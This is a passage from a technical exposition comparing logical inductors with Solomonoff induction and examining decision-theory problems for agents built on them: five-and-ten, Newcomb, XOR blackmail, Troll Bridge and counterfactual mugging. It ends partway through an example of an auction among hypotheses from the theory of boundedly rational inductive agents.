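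The proof of the *Occam bounds* uses similar traders. These bounds relate the limiting price of a sentence φ to κ(φ), the length of the shortest program that prints φ. Trader k buys up to k+1 shares of each sentence whose price is below $2^{-\kappa(\phi)}/(k+1)$. It spends at most $2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$ dollars on each sentence, and these amounts sum to at most one dollar.

For predicting data, domination is a stronger result than the Occam bound. M gives a string of n zeros at least some fixed positive probability for every n, because one short program prints zeros forever. The Occam bound depends on the shortest program that prints the sentence describing that string. That program must specify n, so for most n the guaranteed probability is roughly 1/n or less.

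### Sequences on which M does much worse

The second theorem is that M does not dominate $P_\infty$, meaning that for every constant C there is some string x with $P_\infty(x) > C\,M(x)$. The proof depends on *uniform non-dogmatism*, which extends non-dogmatism from single sentences to theories with infinitely many axioms.

Ordinary non-dogmatism does not guarantee that an infinite set of axioms gets positive probability. A reasoner could give each axiom of set theory a probability of 50% and treat the axioms as independent. The first ten would then have a joint probability of about 0.1%, and all of them together would have probability zero. Uniform non-dogmatism rules this out. If a program can list a sequence of sentences that are jointly consistent with the theory, the inductor gives every sentence in it a limiting probability of at least some fixed ε > 0. If the nth sentence is the conjunction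 of the first n axioms, the entire set of axioms therefore has a limiting probability of at least ε.

This proof also uses a series of traders. Trader k buys at most k+1 shares in the listed sentences, and only at prices below 1/(k+1), so it spends at most a dollar. If no ε worked, some price would fall low enough for trader k to buy all k+1 shares. In a world where every listed sentence is true, those shares are worth k+1 dollars.

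Garrabrant and colleagues separate $P_\infty$ from M using a bit sequence that no program can compute. With all programs numbered, a sequence is *separating* if its ith bit equals the output of program i on input 0 whenever that output is 0 or 1. The other bits can be anything. If a program could compute such a sequence, another program could use it to look up its own bit and output the opposite, which is a contradiction.

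A computer can still list the conditions for a separating sequence one at a time, adding "$b_i$" or "not $b_i$" as it discovers what program i outputs. The conditions are consistent, so $P_\infty$ gives the set of separating sequences positive probability.

M gives this set probability zero. Suppose it gave the set 10%. For some length k, the k-bit strings that begin a separating sequence then have a total probability between 10% and 12%. To find the nth bit of a separating sequence, a program with those strings built in could compute rising estimates of M for their continuations until the estimates added up to 8%, then choose the value of the nth bit that had most of this probability. If the choice were wrong, at least 4% would belong to sequences that are not separating, leaving at most 8% for the separating sequences, which we assumed have 10%. The program would therefore always choose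 correctly and would compute a separating sequence, which is impossible.

The same contrast holds for completions of arithmetic. A completion gives every sentence a truth value consistent with the axioms, so it can be written as an infinite string of bits, but no program can compute it. M gives the set of all completions probability zero, while a logical inductor gives it a positive probability. The inductor does not necessarily favour the completion that is true of the natural numbers.

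A computer can approximate $P_\infty$ by running the market, but not from below, because prices can fall as well as rise. If $P_\infty$ could be approximated from below, it would be one of the predictors in Solomonoff's mixture, and M would dominate it. $P_\infty$ is still limit-computable, as are M's predictions of the next bit, so it meets Leike and Hutter's minimum requirement for an ideal.

### Why M cannot learn arithmetic one axiom at a time

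One might hope to get logical uncertainty out of M directly. Let each bit record whether some sentence of arithmetic is true, and condition M on one more axiom each day, including the axioms of logic. After n days, the probability of a sentence φ would be

$$\frac{M(\phi \text{ and the first } n \text{ axioms})}{M(\text{the first } n \text{ axioms})}$$

Since M gives the set of completions probability zero, the denominator shrinks to zero, and the ratio does not have to settle down.

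As a simplified example, suppose there are infinitely many hypotheses, with prior probabilities of 90%, 9%, 0.9% and so on. The first implies φ, the second implies "not φ", the third implies φ, and so on, alternating. If each new axiom refutes the most probable remaining hypothesis, the probability of φ goes from 91% to 9%, back to 91%, and so on forever. One hypothesis in M's mixture is correct and survives when the data come from a computable source, but none survives in arithmetic. *Embedded Agency* describes the result as wild oscillation, which one can avoid only by restricting the subject and designing a suitable prior for it.

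Logical inductors do not have this problem. By a theorem called *closure under conditioning*, conditioning each day's prices on the axioms listed so far produces another logical inductor, now for the enlarged theory, provided that the list of axioms is efficiently computable. One could therefore start with an inductor for an empty theory and turn it into one for Peano arithmetic by adding one axiom at a time. Uniform non-dogmatism makes this possible because it keeps the denominator in the conditional probabilities away from zero.

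The proof converts bets against the conditional prices into bets against the original ones. Suppose ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents, so the conditional price of φ is 40 cents. A trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells 0.4 shares of ψ, at no net cost. If ψ is false, neither share pays anything. If ψ is true, the trader gains 60 cents when φ is true and loses 40 cents when it is false, exactly as if it had bought φ for 40 cents. Any trader that exploits the conditional prices therefore has a counterpart that exploits the original market. The proof must also handle days when prices do not yet reflect the meaning of "and". For example, "φ and ψ" might cost 12 cents when ψ costs only 1 cent, which would imply a conditional probability of 1,200%, so the definition caps it at 100%.

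### Partial hypotheses and changing beliefs by thinking

*Embedded Agency* points out that an agent smaller than its world may be unable to store even one hypothesis that is right about everything. Traders can act as partial hypotheses because each has to be right about only one pattern in the prices.

This matters most in arithmetic, where every complete predictor in M's mixture fails but many partial patterns always hold. When the data come from a computable source, M does not need partial hypotheses. For example, if every second bit repeats the one before it, the mixture contains predictors that combine this rule with every computable way of predicting the other bits.

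The other difference concerns how beliefs change. Radical probabilism, which a topic page on the forum LessWrong credits to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, rejects the usual link between conditional probabilities and updates. On the standard view, someone who observes E should set their new probability for a claim to their old conditional probability for it given E. Demski identifies two assumptions behind this view that radical probabilism rejects. The first, "empiricism", is that observation is the only legitimate reason to change a belief. The second, "dogmatism of perception", is that whatever one observes gets probability 1.

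Logical inductors violate empiricism. LIA adds another trader to its firm each day, so a price might move from 10% to 30% on a day when the deductive process lists nothing new. An orthodox Bayesian who had made no new observation would have to stay at 10%. Jeffrey also kept the rule that beliefs at any given time must obey the laws of probability, but *Radical Probabilism* notes that inductors' beliefs do so only approximately.

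Bayesians have a Dutch book argument against changing beliefs in any way other than conditioning. If a bookie knows on Monday that a price will rise on Tuesday, it can buy on Monday and sell on Tuesday at a profit. The theorem of no expected net update is a partial answer, because no efficient trader can keep profiting from predictable changes in an inductor's prices, but a bookie with enough computing power to run the market in advance would still profit.

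A Bayesian could also treat the results of thinking as observations and condition on them. With M as the prior, this leads to the oscillation described above. One could instead use the limiting prices of an inductor for pure logic as the prior and condition them on the axioms of arithmetic. But those prices already give probability 1 to everything that logic can prove, including every implication from axioms to theorems, so the resulting reasoner would again be logically omniscient.

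### How observations enter

A logical inductor can receive observations through its deductive process. If a camera records a 1 on day n, the process adds the sentence "$b_n$" to its list, and the market treats it like a newly proved theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest reserving some basic sentences for the pixels of a webcam and others for mathematics, so that one market learns about both. A trader could then bet, for example, that the digits on a screen in front of the webcam will match those of π.

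The other method leaves the deductive process unchanged and conditions the prices on the observed bits. After the string x, the limiting prices assign probability $P_\infty(x1)/P_\infty(x)$ to the next bit being 1.

As stated, the theorems cover only some kinds of data. The deductive process must be computable, and closure under conditioning requires an efficiently computable list of sentences. A series of coin flips satisfies neither condition. Garrabrant and colleagues say that one can build an inductor that receives a random bit each day, but leave out the details.

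### From dominating M to replacing it

The domination theorems compare M with $P_\infty$, the limit of a logical inductor's daily prices $P_1, P_2, \ldots$, and this limit is logically omniscient. The argument for replacing Solomonoff induction thus relies on the daily prices to avoid logical omniscience, but on their limit to outperform M. There is no theorem that the prices on any given day predict bits as well as M does.

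The benefit of strict domination is also narrow. On data from any computable source, both predictors converge to the right probabilities. The theorem establishes that C exists but doesn't give its size. $P_\infty$ gains an unbounded advantage only on data that M's whole mixture predicts badly, such as a completion of arithmetic. M can still be useful outside computable worlds. *Embedded Agency* points out that M's loss relative to each computable predictor is bounded even if the world is uncomputable.

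Some critics reject both ideals. In a comment on the post *Embedded World-Models*, a reader argues that each theory describes a method too powerful to belong to the class of strategies it combines. Solomonoff's predictor combines computable predictors but is not computable, and LIA combines polynomial-time traders but can take longer than polynomial time. Any system that can be run in practice is one member of such a class. If it averages several models or prefers simple ones, it does so internally, and the ideal describes only the extra benefit of doing this on a scale no real system can reach.

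Another reader answered that no one can search the whole game tree in chess, but programs play well by searching a few moves ahead and estimating the rest. The critic replied that many procedures approach the same ideal in the limit, just as many infinite series approach π, and that the ideal does not explain why some of them work well when cut short. This is a good reason not to treat either theory as a design, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. They hope logical induction will have an indirect influence, like that of Solomonoff's idea of rewarding accurate experts and penalizing complex ones. Many successful machine-learning methods combine predictors in a similar way. The objection is weaker against logical induction as a theory of what a computer could believe, because LIA is at least computable.

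Replacing M as an ideal of prediction would not replace AIXI. AIXI's formula needs the probability of each percept under every possible series of actions. Domination limits the loss only on data that arrive, and an agent gets no data about the actions it does not take. According to *Embedded Agency*, M's bounded predictive loss does not require the true environment to be in the mixture, but the known results about how well AIXI acts do require that or something like it. One result is that AIXI earns the highest possible expected reward if the environment is drawn from AIXI's prior, which is almost true by definition. Another is that a version of AIXI that partly randomizes its actions eventually acts optimally in any environment that a randomized program can generate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove no comparable result for an agent that uses a logical inductor, and their theory includes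 no rule for choosing actions.

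## The view that logical induction supplies beliefs but no decision procedure

Garrabrant and colleagues describe LIA as "not a decision-making algorithm". In particular, it cannot choose which questions to work on. Someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture has no way to make the inductor concentrate on sentences that might imply or refute it. The researchers suggest that a more practical program might manage its own computing time, ask a partly trained inductor which facts bear on the conjecture, and sometimes spend the time on training the inductor further, but they call these ideas "purely speculative".

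Another unmet desideratum, sensible reasoning about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, matters more for choosing actions. In 1993, a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be an unexpected kind of elliptic curve, called non-modular. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, logic allows a much worse answer, that 1 would equal 2, because a contradiction implies everything. A logical inductor may give the better kind of answer for a while, because its prices must allow for the theorem being false until the deductive process rules that out. But the price of the theorem's negation converges to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that probabilities conditional on the negation are reasonable along the way.

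An agent that reasons about its own program faces such questions whenever it makes a choice. If a deterministic program compares three actions and will output the first, then "the program outputs the second" is mathematically false, like the negation of Fermat's last theorem, but the agent still needs to know what would follow from it. On the view that logical induction supplies only an agent's beliefs, it doesn't give the agent a way to work this out.

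### Actions as free inputs

AIXI does not have this difficulty, because its formula treats actions as inputs to the environment. Suppose AIXI has learned that its environment gives a reward equal to whatever number it receives. To evaluate the action 10, AIXI uses the environment program's output on the input 10, which is 10. This output is well defined even if AIXI is about to choose 5, because the environment program does not determine its own input. Joint AIXI, a later variant, drops this separation and predicts its own actions along with its percepts.

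*Embedded Agency* illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and looks for the presses that produce the best result. Emmy has no such function to optimize, because she is part of the world she is trying to improve and her choice is a fact about that world.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) examine two standard ways to define what would happen if such an agent took an action. Evidential decision theory adds "I take this action" to the agent's beliefs as new evidence and evaluates how good the world looks under the updated beliefs. Causal decision theory uses a diagram of causes and effects. It cuts the links between the action and its causes, sets the action to the one being considered, and works out the effects.

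Both have problems when the agent is an ordinary part of a deterministic world. A detailed causal diagram of a computer contains transistors, and no single point in it represents "the action". The evidential method requires dividing by the probability of the action, which is zero if the agent knows it will do something else.

A little uncertainty makes the division possible, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Suppose an agent almost always takes the worse of two actions and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. If it learned that it was taking the better action, it should conclude that it was damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset. It may therefore reject the better action because of damage that the action would not cause.

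### The five-and-ten problem

The most natural way to build an agent on a logical inductor is to use the evidential method with the inductor's prices. Researchers call this LIEDT, for logical inductor evidential decision theory. On day n, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

$$E_n(U_n \mid A_n = a) = \frac{E_n\big(U_n\cdot \mathbb{1}(A_n=a)\big)}{P_n(A_n=a)}$$

where $A_n$ is the agent's own action and $U_n$ is its payoff. The numerator counts the payoff only in cases where the agent takes action a. The market can price sentences about the agent's choice because the agent is a program like any other.

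In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants as much money as possible chooses between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that some logical inductors lead this agent to take the 5 again and again.

Suppose the prices on some day are as follows.

| Sentence | Price in dollars |
|---|---|
| The agent takes 5 | 0.99 |
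| The agent takes 5 and gets 5 | 0.99 |
| The agent takes 10 | 0.01 |
| The agent takes 10 and gets 10 | 0.001 |
| The agent takes 10 and gets nothing | 0.009 |

The estimated payoff of taking the 5 is 5 × 0.99/0.99, or 5 dollars. The estimated payoff of taking the 10 is

$$\frac{10\times 0.001 + 0\times 0.009}{0.01} = 1 \text{ dollar}$$

so the agent takes the 5.

A trader that values the 10-dollar bill at 10 dollars can try to correct the second estimate by buying one share of "takes 10 and gets 10" and selling a tenth of a share of "takes 10", at no net cost. If the agent took the 10, the trader would gain 90 cents. But the agent takes the 5, so both sentences are false and neither contract pays anything. A trader that bets on the wrong ratio loses nothing for the same reason.

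Traders can still profit by selling any share that depends on the agent taking the 10, since it never does. Their sales push the last three prices towards zero, but the ratios between them need not change. On a later day, the prices might be 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.00009, and the estimated payoff would still be 1 dollar. If the prices shrink quickly enough, the total profit from selling these shares is finite, so no trader exploits the market. Provability induction and affine coherence force each price to its correct limit of zero, but they don't constrain the ratio of two prices that both approach zero.

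In Garrabrant's construction, one trader in the inductor starts with most of the wealth. It uses this wealth to place conditional bets that keep the estimate for the 5 accurate and the estimate for the 10 near zero. The accurate bets on the 5 break even and the bets on the 10 are void, so the trader keeps its wealth and can repeat the bets the next day.

A commenter on the post asked whether such a rich, perverse trader represents the real difficulty. Sam Eisenstat, who worked on these problems with Garrabrant and Demski, replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones but called that a difficult question. He also pointed out a fix for this example. If the market must respect the logical connectives every day and give probability 1 to whatever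 the agent has already proved, the price of "takes 10 and gets nothing" is exactly zero, and the estimate is correct. The example stands in for harder decisions, where the agent cannot prove what an action would earn and has to generalize from experience.

The problem is older than logical induction. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that relies on proofs instead of probabilities. It takes the 5 if it can prove that doing so yields more than taking the 10, and otherwise takes the 10. Consider the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". If this is provable, a long enough search finds the proof and the agent takes the 5. Both halves of the statement are then true, the second because in logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true. This reasoning works inside the agent's theory, so the theory proves that if the statement is provable, it is true. By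 Löb's theorem, the theory proves the statement itself, and the agent takes the 5.

AIXI can also be wrong about actions it never takes, since a bad prior can make it expect an unexplored action to be harmful. But this mistake is about which environment it is in. Once AIXI knows that the bills are worth their face value, it takes the 10, whereas LIEDT can be nearly certain of the same rule and still take the 5.

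### Forced exploration

The trader who tried to correct the estimate would have made money if the agent had occasionally taken the 10. Garrabrant's modified agent therefore takes any action whose price falls below a small ε, whatever its estimated payoff. If ε is 0.02 and "takes 10" is priced at 0.01, the agent takes the 10. Both contracts then pay, the trader makes its 90 cents a share, and traders who bet that the 10 would earn nothing lose money. In the long run, the proportion of days on which the agent takes the 5 repeatedly returns to about ε or less.

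The reader who worried about perverse traders suggested a remedy with fewer drawbacks, which was to subsidize traders who bet on every action so that the market always gives each action a nonzero probability. Eisenstat replied that this would not be enough, because conditional bets are refunded if their condition fails. Misleading traders therefore lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the action.

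In another version, the agent explores when $S_n$ is true, where $S_n$ is the paradoxical sentence $\chi_n$ with its threshold lowered from 50 cents to ε. The inductor cannot predict when this will happen and assigns it a probability of about ε each day. When the agent explores, it takes the action it least expects to take while exploring. With two actions and an ε of 2%, it therefore takes each action at least about 1% of the time.

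An agent that learns this way and makes many decisions will eventually take a disastrous action just because it has not tried it. Demski's 2021 essay *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives the example of a button that destroys the world, which an agent forced to explore would eventually press. Demski would prefer an agent that, like AIXI, experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. Guaranteeing that such an agent learns probably requires assuming that it believes its world contains no traps.

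Exploration may also mislead the agent. The agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule requires it. Actions taken for these two reasons might differ in how long they take to compute and, more seriously, in how easily others can predict them. The agent learns from exploring how unpredictable actions turn out, but it uses that knowledge to choose actions that others may be able to predict.

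### Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the box and a visible dollar. A predictor has already put 10 dollars in the box if it expected the agent to leave the visible dollar, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory is known for recommending only the closed box, because taking only that box is evidence that it contains the 10 dollars. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the box.

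LICDT, the causal counterpart of LIEDT, judges each action by what happens when the agent takes it while exploring:

$$E_n(U_n \mid A_n = a \text{ and } S_n)$$

Exploration is meant to work like a randomized trial. If the agent takes an action at random, the action should be correlated only with its effects.

Demski tested both rules on problems involving predictors. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses the agent's logical inductor. The closed box contains 10 dollars with probability p, where p is the inductor's price for "the agent takes only the closed box". If the dollar left behind counts as a loss, the agent's expected payoff is 10p − 1 for taking one box and 10p for taking both.

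Demski proved that LIEDT converges to taking both boxes, except when it explores. Through introspection, the inductor estimates p, the predicted probability that the agent takes one box, almost exactly. Conditioning on the agent's action therefore doesn't change that estimate, and the estimated payoff is a dollar higher for taking both boxes, whatever p is. If the agent takes one box in only 1% of cases, p is about 0.01 and its usual payoff is about 10 cents. An agent that reliably took one box would make p nearly 1 and earn about 9 dollars each time.

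The same reasoning makes LIEDT defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that is trying to imitate it. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both start out cooperating, LIEDT will still sometimes defect to explore. Its opponent cannot predict this, so LIEDT gets 3 and learns that defecting yields more than cooperating. As it defects more often, the opponent learns to defect too, and both end up with 1.

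Soares and Fallenstein describe a problem that is usually considered a weakness of evidential decision theory. An agent that trades shares believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is real, and can predict the agent perfectly, will send it a letter demanding 100 million dollars in just two cases:

- There is no scandal, and the agent will pay if it gets the letter.
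- There is a scandal, and the agent will refuse.

The letter explains all this. The problem is called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", because the researcher sends the letter when exactly one of "there is a scandal" and "the agent will pay" is true.

Once the letter arrives, paying indicates that there is no scandal, so evidential decision theory recommends paying, which means losing 100 million dollars instead of 150 million. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. An agent that always pays gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, and loses 100.2 million dollars on average, counting the scandals. An agent that always refuses gets it only when there is a scandal, and loses 0.6 million on average.

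LICDT, however, learns to pay. The researcher predicts even the agent's exploratory actions, so when the agent gets a letter, there is no scandal if it explores by paying and there is one if it explores by refusing. Because the agent treats exploration as a randomized trial, paying appears to prevent scandals.

So the evidential rule takes both boxes and the causal rule pays the blackmailer, the reverse of what their names suggest. Demski's explanation is that the two rules are nearly the same. He expects both to take one box if the predictor knows the agent's action exactly, and both to refuse the blackmailer if the blackmailer can't predict the agent better than the agent can predict itself. If something knows more about the agent's action than the agent does, each rule treats it as an effect of that action. Demski proved that the rules produce the same behaviour when the payoff depends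 only on the action taken and no two actions have the same payoff, but he left the more general comparison as a conjecture.

He later noticed that an agent can also refuse the blackmailer for a bad reason, only because it expects to pay. This can happen if the agent explores by doing the opposite of whatever it is nearly certain it will do, and if scandals are much rarer than exploration. If it often paid, almost every letter would arrive because it was going to pay. On seeing a letter, it would therefore be nearly certain of paying, and the exploration rule would make it refuse. The blackmailer foresees this and usually sends no letter, so the agent avoids the loss.

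### The Troll Bridge

Eisenstat devised a problem in which the safeguard against bad estimates causes the agent to reject a good action. The agent can cross a bridge and gain 10, or stay and gain nothing. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will lose 10.

In the simplest probabilistic version, the agent has a "chicken rule" that makes it immediately take any action it gives probability zero, so it never has to divide by zero when it estimates a payoff. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and doesn't cross if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

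The agent's own theory can then reason as follows.

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. An agent that respects proofs expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it did not cross because crossing looked better.
3. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.
4. Therefore, if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10.

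By Löb's theorem, the theory proves that crossing yields −10. The agent believes this and never crosses, although the bridge would have held if the agent had judged crossing worthwhile.

The agent would give up the 10 points even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point, because it regards the explosion as certain. Its estimate of how likely its own logic is to be faulty has no influence on the result here, although a cautious agent might reasonably stay put if it thought that risk was high.

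For LIEDT, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses in order to explore. According to Demski, an agent using a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 points each time, and then stop once it notices the proof. He did not publish the details of this case. Some readers doubted that the argument applies to a logically uncertain agent, because step 2 assumes that the agent believes whatever is provable. Demski answers that the agent only needs to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one.

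One can block the argument by making the agent's beliefs respond less closely to its proofs. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers this promising but unprincipled. In every other respect, an inductor improves as it responds more closely to proofs, because traders can exploit a looser response, so it would be odd if good decisions required worse beliefs.

### Learning from actions the agent does not take

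Exploration is meant to solve the five-and-ten problem by making the agent observe each action's results. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* instead proposes changing the inductor so that it produces a separate set of prices for each action the agent might take.

In his scheme, each trader takes a possible action as an extra input and outputs a trading strategy. For each action, MarketMaker sets prices against the traders' combined strategy for that action. The agent uses these prices to calculate the expected payoff of each action and takes the one with the highest. Budgeter then evaluates the traders only on the strategies they gave for the action the agent took. The sequence of prices for the chosen actions forms a logical inductor that traders who know what the agent did cannot exploit.

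The scheme relies on the hope that a trader who predicts well for the actions the agent takes will also predict well for the others. Benson-Tilsen writes that it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals", meaning that it may still give an action a bad estimate that the agent never gets to correct. In the five-and-ten problem, a trader could predict 5 dollars for the action "take 5" and 0 dollars for "take 10". The agent would take the 5, Budgeter would ignore the second prediction, and the trader would keep its money. Benson-Tilsen presents the scheme as a natural baseline for later proposals.

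In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski explores a more radical change, which is to add statements of the form "if the agent did B, then A would happen" to the inductor's language. The only fixed rule is that if the agent does B, the statement must agree with what happens. An agent that chose by these statements could cross the Troll Bridge, because it could prove that crossing yields −10 without having to believe the corresponding counterfactual.

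But this freedom makes it hard to learn from experience. Suppose the agent faces a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem, with 1 dollar in view and perhaps 10 in the closed box. Most of the market's money backs the claim that taking both boxes always earns a dollar more than taking one. A rival trader correctly bets that taking one box would earn 10 dollars and taking both would earn 1.

If the agent takes one box, it gets 10 dollars, as the rival predicted. The market's prices may then imply that taking both would have earned 11. Unlike a conditional bet, the rival's bet on the other action is not refunded, and no observation ever settles it in the rival's favour. Demski suspects that the rival could never profit and that the agent's mistake could last forever, though he lists this as something to check.

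He also argues that a bookie can make money from any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. He therefore wants the two to agree in situations that actually arise, but to be able to differ inside a hypothetical argument like the one about the troll. He had not constructed a theory that does this. A human supervisor might help by telling the agent when its expectations about an untaken action look badly wrong, since the agent cannot observe this itself.

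### Computations that the agent cannot set aside

An agent can do badly by deciding only after it has learned something, even if it knows exactly what each action would lead to. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a blackmailer with a computer virus that will cost its victim 150 million dollars unless the victim pays 100 million. The blackmailer will release the virus only if sure that the victim will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a causal decision theorist pays. An agent that would refuse even then would never receive the threat.

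Counterfactual mugging is a similar problem in which the agent learns a fact that it would have done better to ignore. Garrabrant's version can be illustrated with a digit of π that the agent has computed, so it knows whether the digit is odd or even. A powerful predictor knows how the agent would behave in either case but has not computed the digit. The agent can take 5 dollars or 10. If the digit is odd, the agent also gets 100 dollars times the probability the predictor assigned to the agent taking the 5 dollars if the digit were even.

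| Policy | Payoff if odd | Payoff if even | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take 10 if odd, 5 if even | 110 | 5 | 57.50 |

Before computing the digit, an agent that considered both cases equally likely would prefer the second policy. An agent that uses a logical inductor and has already computed the digit does not follow that policy. If the digit is even, the agent cannot get the bonus, and taking the 5 loses 5 dollars. If the digit is odd, nothing the agent does now affects what it would have done in the other case. The agent therefore takes the 10 either way, and the predictor, who knows this, gives it no bonus.

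More data about either action would not solve this problem, so exploration does not help. Garrabrant considers it a problem of *reflective stability*, meaning whether an agent would want to keep its own way of making decisions. Before computing the digit, an agent would want to commit to taking the 5 if the digit was even, or to rewrite its decision rule so that it would. The agent therefore has good reason not to rely on its later choices, even though the self-trust theorem gives a logical inductor good reason to rely on its later beliefs.

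Similar situations also occur in ordinary life. People who have no secret may still refuse to answer certain questions, even when refusing hurts them socially, so that their refusal will reveal nothing when they do have one. Poker players similarly play some hands in ways that lose money, because opponents would otherwise learn too much from how they play the rest.

When the unknown fact is a coin toss, Bayesians can solve the problem with *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed. The agent chooses a whole policy in advance, using the probabilities it held before it saw the coin, and then follows that policy whatever it sees. In the example, the agent would give odd and even 50% each and choose the second policy.

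For a digit of π, it is unclear which prior the agent should return to. A logically omniscient prior already gives the correct digit probability 1. A logical inductor had a price near 50 cents for "the digit is even" on some earlier day, but its prices that day were also less accurate about everything else, including how the predictor would reason about the agent. Conditioning those earlier prices on what the inductor has since observed does not recover its present beliefs, because many of the changes came from computing for longer. Garrabrant reports that an earlier attempt to give logical inductors a usable prior does not work for this purpose.

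*Embedded Agency* lists this problem, which it calls "logical updatelessness", among the main open problems in decision theory. Demski's 2021 essay also leaves it open, even assuming that his approach to counterfactuals succeeds. Both obstacles arise when one adds a decision rule to an inductor whose beliefs alone have to meet a standard. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) instead applies a similar standard to the decisions themselves.

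## The view that the standard should apply to decisions

Oesterheld and colleagues keep the requirement that no efficient strategy can beat the learner indefinitely, but apply it to an agent's choices and rewards rather than its beliefs. They call an agent that meets it a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA.

In each round t, the agent sees a finite list of options, picks one and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The next list may depend on its earlier choices, but the agent aims only for the highest reward in the current round. Only the option it takes has a reward. Multi-armed bandit theory, the standard theory of repeated choices, also assigns rewards to the options an agent passes up, and judges the agent by the reward it missed.

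An example shows why the theory leaves those rewards out. An agent must choose between a sure 0.5 and an "adversarial" option, which pays 1 if the agent's program picks the sure 0.5 in this same decision and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance. If it was going to pick the sure 0.5, the adversarial option would be worth 1, which is better. If it was going to pick the adversarial option, that option would be worth 0, and the sure 0.5 would be better. So no agent can be logically omniscient and also pick the better option here. The choice is easier for a learner, because the adversarial option pays 0 every time the learner takes it.

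### Promises and tests

The agent chooses an option and states an estimate $e_t$ of the reward it will get. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option and estimates the reward for choosing it. The criterion is relative to a class of hypotheses, such as all those that run within some time limit.

The first requirement is that the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

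$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t)\ \le\ 0$$

This alone does not constrain the agent's choices, since an agent can make terrible choices and estimate their results correctly.

The other requirement concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's estimate. If a hypothesis does this only finitely many times, the agent can ignore it. If it does so infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. There must be a set M of rounds in which the agent took the recommended option, and the hypothesis's *record* on those rounds,

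$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t - h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the promised reward, must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. A few broken promises are not enough.

Suppose that in each round $t$ the agent chooses between a bet that pays the binary digit of π at position $2^t$ and a known payment $x_t$ between 0 and 1. One hypothesis always recommends the known payment and promises exactly $x_t$. This promise always holds, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict these digits, its tests of the bet pay 0.5 on average and the hypothesis's record rises, so the agent's estimates must eventually reach 0.49 as well. The same holds for 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimates must therefore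 eventually be nearly as high as the larger of 0.5 and $x_t$, and because it may not overestimate, it must also earn that much. To do so, it must take the bet when $x_t$ is below 0.5 and the known payment when $x_t$ is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues explain why an agent can't just drop the promises and follow whichever policy has earned the most on average when tried. Suppose the options are numbers and the reward is the number chosen. An agent could test "take the largest" mainly in rounds where every number is below 0.5, and test a worse policy mainly in rounds with larger numbers, so that the worse policy has the higher average. Promises correct for this because each one refers to a particular round. If "take the largest" comes with a promise of exactly the largest number in that round, the promise is always kept, whichever rounds the agent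 tests it in.

### An auction among hypotheses

An agent can meet the criterion by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis starts with no money and receives a small allowance each round, for example $1/(n\,i^2)$ for the ith hypothesis in round n. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward.

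This example applies two hypotheses to the adversarial offer. Hypothesis A, first on the list, recommends the adversarial option and promises 1. Hypothesis S, second, recommends the sure option and promises 0.5. If A wins the opening tie, the first eight rounds go as follows.

| Round | A's bid | S's bid | Option taken | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | adversarial | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | adversarial | 0 |
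| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | adversarial | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.46 | sure | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.50 | adversarial | 0 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.50 | sure | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.50 | sure | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.50 | adversarial | 0 |

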